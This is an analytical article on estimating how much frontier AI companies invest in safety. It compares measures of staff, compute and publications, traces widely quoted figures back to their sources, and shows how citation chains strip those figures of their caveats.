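# Reconciling conflicting estimates of how much AI labs invest in safety

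## What is being estimated and why the figures disagree

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's use of computing power, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced of them. Frontier developers put much of their effort into making models more capable and serving customers. They also do safety work, which includes research on how to keep models under control, tests for dangerous abilities, filters against misuse and protection against theft.

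Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that an AI company devotes to making its systems safe, under a stated definition of "safe". Its size matters for policy. Proposals to slow the most advanced AI development would move computing power into safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. To check that shift, a government would need to know how much computing power safety research received beforehand. No developer publishes a full account of its safety investment, so outsiders estimate it from what they can see. Their estimates for a single company can differ by a factor of ten or more.

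### Money, staff and compute

Analysts count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one FTE. Compute is computing power, usually on specialised chips, and research compute is the part a company uses for experiments and training rather than serving customers. Measuring investment in money covers both staff and compute, since companies pay for salaries and chips.

Safety staff, compute and spending need not rise and fall together, so a count of staff cannot reliably stand in for a budget. An invented company, Lab A, has only two costs, pay and compute. In its first year it has 1,000 employees at an average cost of $500,000, and it spends $1.5 billion on compute. Fifty employees work on safety and use 3 per cent of the compute. Safety therefore accounts for 5 per cent of staff but 3.5 per cent of the budget, or $70 million out of $2 billion.

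In the second year, Lab A doubles its compute spending to $3 billion and grows to 1,500 employees at the same average cost. The share of staff working on safety rises from 5 to 6 per cent, or 90 people, while the share of compute used for safety falls from 3 to 2 per cent. Safety spending rises by half to $105 million, but falls to 2.8 per cent of the larger total budget. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either a rise or a cut in Lab A's investment in safety, depending on the measure it used.

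Real safety work varies in the same way. Some of it is mostly labour. Anthropic has said that safety research does not usually need compute on the scale of frontier training, so a share of compute does not measure the overall effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news account of figures the company released. Other safety work relies largely on compute. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the compute cost of whatever it covers. Such a system can grow with the workload while the safety team stays the same size.

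A share also depends on its denominator, the total it is measured against. For staff, this may be all employees or only the researchers. There are more choices for compute. Gan's model divides a lab's compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety can come from either of the other two, so a rise in the safety share doesn't show which one it came from. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses finer categories in its proposal for regular public reports on compute. Its made-up report for one company over a fortnight has 21 per cent of compute serving customers, 4 per cent running classifiers (programs that screen for misuse), 64 per cent in research and development that advances capabilities, 4 per cent in other research and development, and 7 per cent idle. If we assume for simplicity that the "other" research is all safety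 research, three figures for safety are correct: 4 per cent of all compute, about 6 per cent of research and development compute, or 8 per cent of all compute if classifiers are included.

### A ladder of three scopes

The 8 per cent and 4 per cent figures differ because they have different scopes, meaning they count different kinds of work as safety. Most published figures fit one of three scopes, each containing the one before.

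- The narrow scope is research on controlling future systems, meaning models more capable than today's.
- The middle scope is all technical safety work on models. It adds training present models to behave well, testing them for dangerous abilities, studying their inner workings, and building and running automatic filters and monitors.
- The wide scope is all safety, security, moderation and policy work. It adds the people who guard the company's systems against intruders, review content, ban abusive accounts and deal with regulators.

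Each wider scope includes the narrower ones, so a company's count on a given date can't fall as the scope widens. If one source's narrow count is higher than another's wide count for the same company and date, at least one of the counts is wrong.

Companies do not organise their teams along these lines. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the Alignment team's work to keep future models "helpful, honest, and harmless", which fits the narrow scope. The same team also does work in the middle scope, developing training methods and a persona for Claude, the company's current model. An outsider who counts the team's members cannot tell how they divide their time.

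Work that serves both safety and commercial ends is even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists research on safety and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) among activities with both a public benefit and a "for-profit value". A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, may make it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that advances capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety, though they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. According to IT之家, Anthropic used a similar rule for its own compute figures, excluding work that advanced both from safety research, and called its estimate conservative for that reason. Counting that work as safety research would produce a larger figure from the same logs. The scope of an estimate is therefore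 incomplete without a rule for mixed work.

### Five kinds of evidence

Company disclosures are figures that a developer publishes about itself. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers, among other things, how it allocates its compute. IT之家 reports that about 6 per cent of the company's research and development compute went to safety research during a week in July. Only Anthropic can read its own logs, and it argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But it also chose the definitions and the week. It plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such figures, which would partly address that concern.

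Headcounts usually come from outsiders. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a survey of organisations across the field, estimates the number of FTEs at each one from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output. Its author calls each figure "an intuitive guess" and concedes that the method can miss people who work on safety only some of the time. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) calls her own count "a rough estimate". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short notice of her column, gives the result as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and complains that what is being counted is not defined.

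Publication counts use research papers as a proxy for the work behind them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,157 papers on generative AI from five companies and, with the help of a language model, classed 383 of them as research on safety and reliability. Anyone can repeat such a count, which is not true of most evidence in this field. But it covers only what companies choose to publish, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep findings internal. It also gives a paper that took two people a month the same weight as one that took twenty people a year.

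A budget reconstruction takes what is known of a company's finances and tries to divide the spending into categories. Epoch AI has done this for Anthropic, using a press report that the company projected a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI splits these into compute for research and development, other compute, and the rest, but it cannot separate staff pay from other expenses, and it has no category for safety. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page, has the same problem with Google DeepMind, where safety research has no budget line of its own. Reconstructions therefore estimate total spending better than safety spending, for which the analyst has to assume a percentage.

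Testimony comes from people with inside knowledge, through interviews, memos or leaked notes. One example is a New Yorker investigation into OpenAI, summarised by the newsletter Tech Brew. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems, but the magazine reported that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Insiders can reveal information that companies would not publish, but they may misremember or bear a grudge, and readers seldom learn how they got their numbers.

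Because these weaknesses differ, the estimates can be triangulated, which means checking one quantity with several kinds of evidence whose errors have different causes. A headcount comes out too low when people are missing from LinkedIn, and a disclosure may come out too high when a company picks a flattering definition. These errors are unlikely to match, so agreement between a headcount and a disclosure on the size of a team is stronger evidence than agreement between two headcounts that both relied on LinkedIn.

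Here are some of the figures in circulation, with what each one measures.

| Figure | Unit | Scope | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% pledged | OpenAI's computing power | Narrow | Mid-2023 | Tech Brew |
| 1–2% received | OpenAI's computing power | Narrow | Mid-2023 until the team's dissolution | Tech Brew |
| About 20% added | Compute cost of the work that OpenAI monitors | Monitoring only | August 2026 | Constantin |
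| About 6% | Anthropic's research and development compute | Middle, without mixed work or classifiers | 13–20 July 2026 | IT之家 |
| 15 | FTEs at OpenAI | Middle | 2025 | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| About 200 | People at OpenAI | Undefined | March 2026 | Mentat |
| 3.4% | All staff at four developers | Undefined | March 2026 | Mentat |
| 18% | Generative AI papers from five companies | Technical and policy research | January 2020 to March 2025 | Strauss and colleagues |

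### Three causes of disagreement

Figures like these can disagree because they measure different quantities, because they describe different dates, or because somebody has made a mistake.

Much of the spread in the table arises because the estimates measure different quantities. A share of papers and a share of staff need not match, even at one company in one year. Matching figures can be just as misleading. For example, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its compute to one team in 2023, and its monitoring system had an overhead of 20 per cent in 2026. The second figure does not show that OpenAI kept its pledge, because the overhead is an addition to one part of the company's compute, not a share of the whole.

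The date of an estimate matters more here than in most industries because total spending grows so fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If total compute spending quadruples in a year, a safety programme with a constant compute budget would lose three quarters of its share.

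Sometimes figures disagree because one is wrong, as is probably the case in press accounts of Anthropic's September disclosure. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12 per cent of the compute used for research and development done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12 per cent as the share of all research and development compute that went to AI-driven work. Unless both shares happen to be 12 per cent, one of the two outlets misread the disclosure.

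Averaging conflicting estimates helps only with error. Suppose three people count the same invented team of 50 on the same day, under the same definition, and get 45, 52 and 56. The mean is 51, closer to the truth than any of the three counts, because the mistakes partly cancel. They would not cancel if all three people had used a staff directory that omits contractors. Averaging does not help when the estimates measure different quantities. The mean of OpenAI's pledged 20 per cent and Anthropic's 6 per cent is 13 per cent, which does not describe either lab's share of anything. An average over two dates is hardly better, since it may be correct only for some day in between that no one asked about.

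The analyst therefore begins by tracing each figure to its origin, since its meaning can change as one account repeats another, and then writes down exactly what it measures. Both steps must come before putting the figures on the same definition, total and date, and checking whether rival staff counts really conflict. The analyst then removes people, dollars and projects that appear twice, along with reports that rest on the same source. Where no direct figure survives, the analyst may still be able to set upper and lower limits. Combining estimates comes last, and anyone who quotes the result has to include its definition, date and margin of uncertainty.

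## Tracing a quoted figure to its origin

Most people who quote a figure on AI safety took it from an article that cites a report, which may in turn cite a blog post. To trace the figure, the analyst follows the citations back to whoever counted, calculated or guessed it. At each step, the analyst copies the sentence containing the figure and compares it with the corresponding sentence in the cited source. The number often stays the same while the words around it change. For example, one writer may omit the year and the next may omit "roughly".

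### "About 400 people work on AI safety"

This figure goes back to a 2022 estimate by Stephen McAleese. McAleese went through the field one organisation at a time and arrived at the full-time equivalent of about 300 technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, who mostly study policy and governance. The estimate covers only work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, so it excludes most research on biased algorithms or self-driving cars.

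Some of the ranges were very wide. For the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, McAleese first gave a best guess of 10 people and a range of 5 to 70. After readers objected, McAleese eventually lowered the estimate to 4, with a range of 3 to 10. Other comments led McAleese to delete two organisations, add several more, and raise the entries for OpenAI and DeepMind from 5 people to 10. One reader thought the non-technical total should be about 55 instead of 93. McAleese warned that the list probably missed some groups, so the true number could be higher, but suggested about 100 as a conservative order of magnitude for the whole field.

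The figure passed into general use as "about 400 people work on AI safety", without a year, a range or any mention of existential risk. Someone later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, what date the number was for. The date matters because McAleese expected the field to keep growing by 10 to 30 per cent a year. At those rates, the 300 technical researchers in 2022 would alone become somewhere between 440 and 860 by 2026, so 400 is probably too low for the whole field in that year.

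The figure is also a poor guide to what AI companies invest. OpenAI and DeepMind together accounted for about 20 of the 400 people. Many of the others worked at non-profits, at universities, or on their own.

Some figures come from a database instead of a person. Before McAleese's estimate, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had put the number of people working on existential risk from AI at about 300, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 to 1,500. It drew on AI Watch, an online list of people and organisations in the field. A prominent introduction to effective altruism also gave about 300 and cited AI Watch. Because both used the same list, their agreement was weak evidence that the figure was right. One reader who checked the list found that several well-known researchers and at least four organisations were missing.

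### "1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are on safety"

The second chain starts from a far more prominent source. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, states that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". The two sources it cites for the figure cover AI research of every kind, most of it from universities, and neither gives a range of 1 to 3 per cent.

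The older source is a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of the scientific literature that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite each other. They looked for clusters on three technical topics:

- robustness, or preventing failures in unusual or hostile conditions;
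- interpretability;
- reward learning, in which a system works out from people what its goal should be.

A keyword search produced 42 candidate clusters. Toner and Acharya read titles from each and kept 13, then read a random sample of abstracts and discarded any cluster in which fewer than 40 per cent of papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters held 15,197 papers, equal to about 0.8 per cent of the more than 1.9 million papers in clusters consisting mostly of AI papers. They concluded that safety research "may make up less than 1 percent" of AI research.

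Toner and Acharya called the brief exploratory and listed errors that made the count too high and others that made it too low. Some of the 15,197 papers were not about safety at all. Weighting each cluster by the share of its papers they judged relevant leaves about 12,700, or 0.7 per cent of the total. The count also missed safety papers in all the other clusters. The choice of topics affected the result too. More than a quarter of the papers came from the reward learning clusters, which were largely about robots, and they thought much of that work had motives other than safety.

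Bengio and colleagues' other source is a web page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project within CSET. The project's staff trained a machine-learning model to pick out safety articles from a very large collection of scholarly writing. *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. The count includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and it leaves out work that companies kept private. The project used its own definition of AI safety because, as *How we define AI safety* explains, no accepted standard existed. That definition was much wider than Toner and Acharya's three topics and covered subjects such as algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

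Bengio and colleagues seem to have drawn a range around "less than 1 per cent" and "2 per cent". They kept the word "estimated" and correctly described the figure as a share of publications, but left out the dates and the two definitions. They also used the figure in a new way, to support the claim that humanity devotes far fewer resources to safety than to making AI more powerful. A share of papers is only indirect evidence for that. Later in the article, they call on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A reader could easily compare 1 to 3 per cent with that third and conclude that spending must rise at least tenfold, but the 1 to 3 per cent is a share of papers, not of spending.

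The page they cited has changed since they consulted it in February 2024. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* now covers 2019 to 2024, so an analyst who follows the link will find different counts and should note the date of the visit. The new version helps settle whether the figure describes companies. Its country shares imply a worldwide total of about 56,000 safety articles, and the ten companies with the most, led by Google and Microsoft, account for 1,787, or about 3 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten.

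Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the 2 per cent with two caveats, that the researchers had chosen a broad definition and that not all safety research appears in public papers. It also gave separate shares for American authors (5 per cent) and for China (1 per cent), a difference that the worldwide average hides. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) presented the same result as evidence about "the industry's research focus", which changed the population from all AI researchers to companies. The count of company papers by Strauss and colleagues, described earlier, put safety and reliability at 18 per cent of generative AI papers from five companies. That count used a different definition and a narrower set of papers, but its result is still far from the 2 per cent that a reader might take as the industry's share.

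A similar number from another source may not confirm the quoted figure, because the two can measure different things. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put safety-relevant work at about 2 per cent of papers at the top machine-learning venues. Those venues publish a small, selective part of all AI research, so the two figures could easily have differed without either being wrong.

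### "A single transatlantic flight"

The third chain is only a few days long. On 18 March 2026, Olson wrote in her Bloomberg column that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She based the remark on a rough estimate of her own of safety staff at four companies.

Within days, the website Intelligibberish repeated Olson's remark as fact and applied it to the whole industry. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* asked readers to imagine putting "every person in the AI industry" whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm on the plane, and concluded, "They'd all fit. Easily." It attributed this conclusion to Olson but dropped her "might" and "rough estimate". Olson had counted only four companies, leaving out Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which are all among the ten companies that publish the most safety papers. Intelligibberish also wrote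 only about catastrophic harm, while Olson's opening mentions AI's errors and its effects on mental health, which suggests a broad idea of safety.

Olson is partly responsible. Her first sentence refers to people working on AI safety without naming any companies, so a hurried reader could take it to mean everyone in the field. The image of a single aeroplane is also much easier to remember than the conditions attached to it.

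Intelligibberish then added a smaller number that could mislead in another way. It reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and in February had disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team. The article described this as "seven people" in a company racing to build artificial general intelligence, but seven was the size of one team. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, nearly thirty times as many.

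Mentat used the same column but reported the figure more carefully. In its notice, Mentat names the four companies and describes the number as a columnist's tally. It adds that the total combines about 200 people at OpenAI with two or three at xAI, so the average describes neither company well.

### Exact numbers in machine-written wikis

Even a careful restatement can make a figure look more exact than it is. A fact box in Mentat's notice gives the safety share of staff as 3.4 per cent. The decimal place comes from dividing roughly 373 people by a workforce of "11,000+". Olson's count is a rough estimate, so an error of up to a fifth in either direction would be unsurprising, and would put the share anywhere between 2.7 and 4.1 per cent.

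Wikis written by language models take this further because they collect figures from many places and put them in a uniform format. The invented table below uses that format for the three figures traced above.

| Metric | Value |
|---|---|
| People working on AI safety | 400 |
| Safety share of AI research | 2% |
| Safety share of AI lab staff | 3.4% |

The rows describe different things at different times, though they appear to describe the same thing at the same time. The 400 are full-time equivalents around the world in 2022, the 2 per cent covers articles published between 2017 and 2022, and the 3.4 per cent refers to employees of four companies in March 2026. Few of the 400 worked at those companies, so it is a coincidence that the figures seem consistent. If 400 people were 3.4 per cent of the companies' staff, the companies would employ about 11,800 people, which is close to the real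 total of more than 11,000.

The figures in *Safety Spending at Scale*, a machine-written wiki page from EA Crux Project, are inconsistent. The page puts global spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year and investment in capabilities at more than $100 billion. It gives the ratio as roughly 100 to 1 up to 150 to 1, but dividing $100 billion by the two ends of the safety range gives 80 to 1 and 143 to 1. The page's next sentence puts current safety funding at about $500 million, which would make the ratio 200 to 1. The page warns that the figures depend heavily on the definition of safety spending, but a reader who copies only the ratio will omit that warning. An analyst can use such a page to find leads, but should not use its numbers as evidence without finding where they came from.

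### Research on how citation distorts claims

Scholars have studied the same problem in medicine, where citation chains are longer and easier to reconstruct. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg found 242 English-language medical papers with statements on the subject, collected the 675 citations given for those statements, classed each as supportive, neutral or critical, and mapped them as a network. A colleague checked the data extracted from 17 per cent of the papers.

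Ten papers with original data stood out in the network. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten. Greenberg also counted citation paths, the routes a reader could follow from paper to paper, and found 220,553 that supported the belief. Sixty-three per cent of all paths in the network ran through one review article, which contained no original data. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors cited the critical papers as often as the supportive ones, five of the six critical papers became authorities too.

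Some of the distortions were changes of wording. One study had found no trace of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Ten years later, 7,848 supportive citation paths ran through those three citations. Another study had suggested that the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the protein came first. Greenberg called this "citation transmutation", the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Nine of the 37 citations given for the claim about timing led to papers that did not mention the subject.

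Greenberg studied one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so his percentages can't show how common such distortions are. However, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes an analysis that found a similar pattern in 51 follow-up studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but only two cited an article that questioned whether the operation worked.

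Writers on AI safety investment have less room to cite selectively than the authors Greenberg studied, because they often have only one count to cite, while Greenberg's authors could choose between supportive and critical data. Changes of wording occur in both literatures. Intelligibberish changed Olson's "might" in the same way that later authors changed "may represent early changes".

Ole Bjørn Rekdal's *Academic Urban Legends* (2014) is a case study of a single claim. Rekdal started with a sentence from a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson, which Lusk reproduces in *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* Larsson wrote that people wrongly believed spinach to be rich in iron because a misplaced decimal point had exaggerated its iron content tenfold, and he cited a 1981 article by Hamblin. Rekdal looked up that article and found that Hamblin gave no reference for the decimal error and no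 names or dates to check it by, according to a passage quoted in *Academic urban legends about spinach and iron*. Numerous authors had repeated the story anyway. A blogger at The Scholarly Kitchen, which covers academic publishing, admitted in 2014 to setting Rekdal's article aside at first on the assumption that it was another retelling of the decimal error.

The legend was itself an attempt to correct a myth, which may have made people less inclined to check it. Another researcher, Mike Sutton, had already argued that the high iron values had other causes, such as contamination during the analysis or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. *The wrong old narrative* later identified a real decimal error in a 1939 *Science* article, but it concerned dried peas and beans. The paper suggests that a nutrition expert, Arnold Bender, remembered the error decades later and attached it to spinach.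 If so, he applied a real error to the wrong food, much as DailyAI applied a figure for all AI research to the industry.

Publishing a correction may not stop people from citing a flawed figure. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a claim is entrenched, authors keep citing it approvingly despite criticism. An analyst should therefore not assume that a figure is sound because nobody has retracted it, or that everyone who still uses it knows of the objections.

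### Signs of a detached figure

An analyst with dozens of figures to check can start with those that seem to have lost their caveats. The easiest sign to spot is a missing date, which the present tense often hides. "There are about 400 people" sounds current in any year. A missing scope is nearly as easy to spot. If readers can't tell from the sentence whether a content moderator counts, the writer probably left out a definition or never had one.

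A widened population is harder to see because the sentence still reads naturally. The analyst has to compare the noun in the quoted sentence with the noun at the origin. "AI publications" may have become "AI research", then "the industry", then "effort". A hypothetical headline, "Only 2 per cent of the AI industry's effort goes into safety", omits the date and scope and changes both who and what is being measured. A reader who saw only the headline would have no reason to suspect that the 2 per cent came from a count of articles written mostly at universities.

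The last sign appears only when the analyst compares several sources. If five articles give the same unusual number, the analyst should trace each article's citations back to the original source. If all five lead to the same spreadsheet, they count as one estimate. Identical rounding also suggests a shared source, since people who count independently seldom get exactly the same answer.

A figure with all these signs, such as the 2 per cent, may still be right. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* repeated the analysis with data for 2018 to 2023. The number of safety articles had risen to about 45,000, but their share was again about 2 per cent because AI research as a whole had grown too. The Observatory used its own model again and warned that it produces false positives, so the repeat mainly shows that the share was stable. Toner and Acharya provide better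 support because they used a different method. They found a lower share, as one would expect from their narrower definition. It is therefore reasonable to say that safety made up a low single-digit percentage of AI publications in those years, however many people copied that claim from one another.

If an analyst cannot trace a figure back to a count, they have learned only that the figure has no known support. Rekdal's search left the claim of a decimal error without evidence, but it could not establish how much iron spinach contains. Similarly, failing to find the source of a claim that a lab spends 1 per cent of its budget on safety is not evidence that the lab spends more.

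## Recording what each figure measures

After tracing a figure to its origin, the analyst writes a claim record for it, stating what the figure measures and how far to trust it. A colleague should be able to tell from the records alone whether two figures are comparable. Each record has nine fields.

- Quantity: the thing counted and its unit, such as people, dollars or papers.
- Scope: as the source defines it, including the rule for mixed work.
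- Denominator: written out in full, or "none" if the source gives only a count.
- Population: the companies, and the parts of each company, that the figure covers.
- Date: the period the figure describes, which may end long before publication, and the version of the source.
- Method: the steps that led from the raw evidence to the number.
- Access and interest: what the source was able to see, and what it might gain from a high or low figure.
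- Caveats: the source's own warnings, in its own words where possible.
- Likely direction of error: whether the figure is probably too high or too low, and why.

The last field records the analyst's own judgement, which depends on the question being asked. A count of papers can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many people work on safety, so the analyst should write down which question the judgement refers to.

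### Three studies of company publications

Three studies of what AI companies publish cover some of the same companies but measure different things, which shows why a record needs so many fields.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams wanted to show funders which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were neglecting. They searched the companies' websites and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers. They collected arXiv papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read each paper's title and abstract, and more if they were unsure, then sorted the relevant papers into categories.

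Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has no Anthropic papers, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then kept papers that contained at least one of a long list of words, including "safety", "control", "evaluation" and "trust", and had a language model remove those that were not about safety or reliability.

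For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles of posts on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and of papers in DeepMind's publication index. He used Gemini, Google's language model, to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

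| Field | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 80 safety papers | 383 safety and reliability papers | Safety share of publications over time |
| Scope | Technical research to prevent large-scale misuse or accidents | Technical and policy research, before and after a model's release | Whatever Gemini judged to be safety |
| Denominator | None | 2,540 papers on generative AI | 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, each taken separately |
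| Population | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google, including DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Date | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 | From 2016 (OpenAI), 2021 (Anthropic) and 2023 (DeepMind) to 2025 |
| Method | People read titles and abstracts | Keywords, then a language model read titles and abstracts | A language model read titles |
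| Access and interest | Public documents; aims to guide funders | Public documents; wants companies to share more data | Public documents; thinks the safety share should be very high |
| Main caveat | Leaves out unpublished research | Probably understates the companies' research impact, because Meta's website was not searched | Treats a blog post and a paper as equal units |
| Likely error as a guide to effort | Cannot give a share | Too high | Unclear, with large errors in both directions |

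Even the name "DeepMind" has more than one meaning in the table. Strauss and colleagues combine DeepMind with the rest of Google. Delaney and colleagues include Google Brain only from April 2023, when it merged with DeepMind. An analyst who recorded only "DeepMind" for both studies would be comparing a whole company's research with that of one division.

### Checking the denominator

The table's figure of 2,540 company papers is the sum of the 383 that Strauss and colleagues list under "safety & reliability" and the 2,157 they list under "all generative AI". The "all" category must leave out the safety papers, because the abstract puts the whole collection, including university papers, at 9,439, and the four entries reach that total only when added together (383 and 2,157 for companies, 795 and 6,104 for universities). Safety and reliability therefore account for 15 per cent of the company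 papers. The 18 per cent quoted in earlier sections is too high because it comes from dividing 383 by 2,157, which leaves the safety papers out of the total.

The same problem affects a second table, which credits each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. The table lists 255 safety papers and 1,272 papers on "all generative AI". The second figure excludes the safety papers, since the paper elsewhere gives the companies' adjusted total as 1,527, the sum of the two. The correct safety share is therefore about 17 per cent, rather than the 20 per cent obtained by dividing 255 by 1,272, and is close to the 16 per cent that Strauss and colleagues give in a footnote.

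Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers in the adjusted total, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. The 17 per cent figure therefore reflects Google's publications much more than those of OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that feature most often in arguments over safety spending.

Delaney and colleagues counted only papers on safety, so their study does not show what share of the companies' research is on safety. Its percentages are easy to misread. An early version reports that 11 per cent of relevant papers were on safety evaluations, or tests for dangerous properties. The 11 per cent is a share of the safety papers only, so safety evaluations could make up any smaller share of the companies' research as a whole.

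The version matters too. The early version, dated September 2024, counts 61 papers. *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), an October post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces a summary that counts 80. An analyst who saw the two counts in separate articles could easily mistake the difference for growth in safety research, although both cover the same 31 months.

### What counts as a safety paper

The 80 papers amount to about 31 a year from three companies, while Strauss and colleagues' 383 amount to about 73 a year from five. The two extra companies and the different dates explain some of the gap, but Strauss and colleagues also include policy, privacy and work on bias, which Delaney and colleagues mostly leave out. Strauss and colleagues' testing category covers "performance benchmarking", so a paper that measures a model's capabilities may count as safety and reliability research.

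Strauss and colleagues got a much smaller figure from the same collection when they searched more narrowly, for papers on high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 67 company papers, or 4 per cent of the adjusted total, dealt with any of these topics.

Mixed work matters just as much in the count by Delaney and colleagues. Their largest category, with 21 of the 61 papers in the early version, covers better ways of using human feedback to train models. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, which makes chatbots less offensive and also far more useful to customers. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research and says that it was. Someone who disagreed could remove up to a third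 of the papers from the early count.

The method also affects which posts count as safety. Finke's classifier used only titles, and some safety posts, such as Anthropic's alignment post *Putting up Bumpers*, are hard to identify from the title alone. Rounding the classifier's probabilities adds another error. If Gemini gave each of ten posts a 40 per cent chance of being about safety, about four of them probably would be, but Finke's rule would count none.

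Strauss and colleagues' model had abstracts for all but 92 papers. They identify the model as OpenAI's o3-mini in one place and o4-mini in another, and anyone repeating the count would need to know which they used.

### Why safety's share of papers exceeds its share of staff

Safety makes up about 17 per cent of the papers in Strauss and colleagues' adjusted count, but only about 3.4 per cent of the staff in Olson's. The counts cover different companies and dates, and the gap also depends on how much safety staff publish compared with other staff. If a share *s* of staff work on safety and publish *r* times as many papers per head as everyone else, safety's share of papers is *rs* / (*rs* + 1 − *s*). For 3.4 per cent of staff to produce 17 per cent of papers, *r* has to be about 5.7.

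Safety can make up a much larger share of a lab's papers than of its staff, partly because most employees publish nothing. At an invented company, Lab B, 40 of the 1,000 staff do safety research and publish 20 papers a year. Another 360 do other research and publish 100, and the remaining 600 work in sales, operations and other jobs and publish none. Safety therefore accounts for 4 per cent of all staff, 10 per cent of research staff and 17 per cent of papers. The second figure is higher than the first only because it leaves out the 600 staff who don't do research. The third is higher still because Lab B's safety researchers publish almost twice as many papers per head as its other researchers.

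Companies have good reasons to publish more of their safety work than of their capabilities work. Anthropic's 2023 statement says of capabilities research, "We generally don't publish this kind of work", because the company did not want to speed up AI progress. The statement also describes a "steady stream" of safety research that Anthropic had released for others to use. A company that strictly follows such a policy could publish mostly safety research even if its safety team is very small.

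DeepMind's reasons are more commercial. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises an April 2025 Financial Times investigation, reports that DeepMind's management sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked others. The restrictions applied to papers with sensitive information about Gemini, among others.

Universities offer a rough comparison, since academics have less reason to withhold work that improves models. In Strauss and colleagues' adjusted count, safety and reliability made up 12 per cent of university papers and 17 per cent of company papers. Selective publishing may explain part of the difference, but companies may also devote a larger share of their research to safety.

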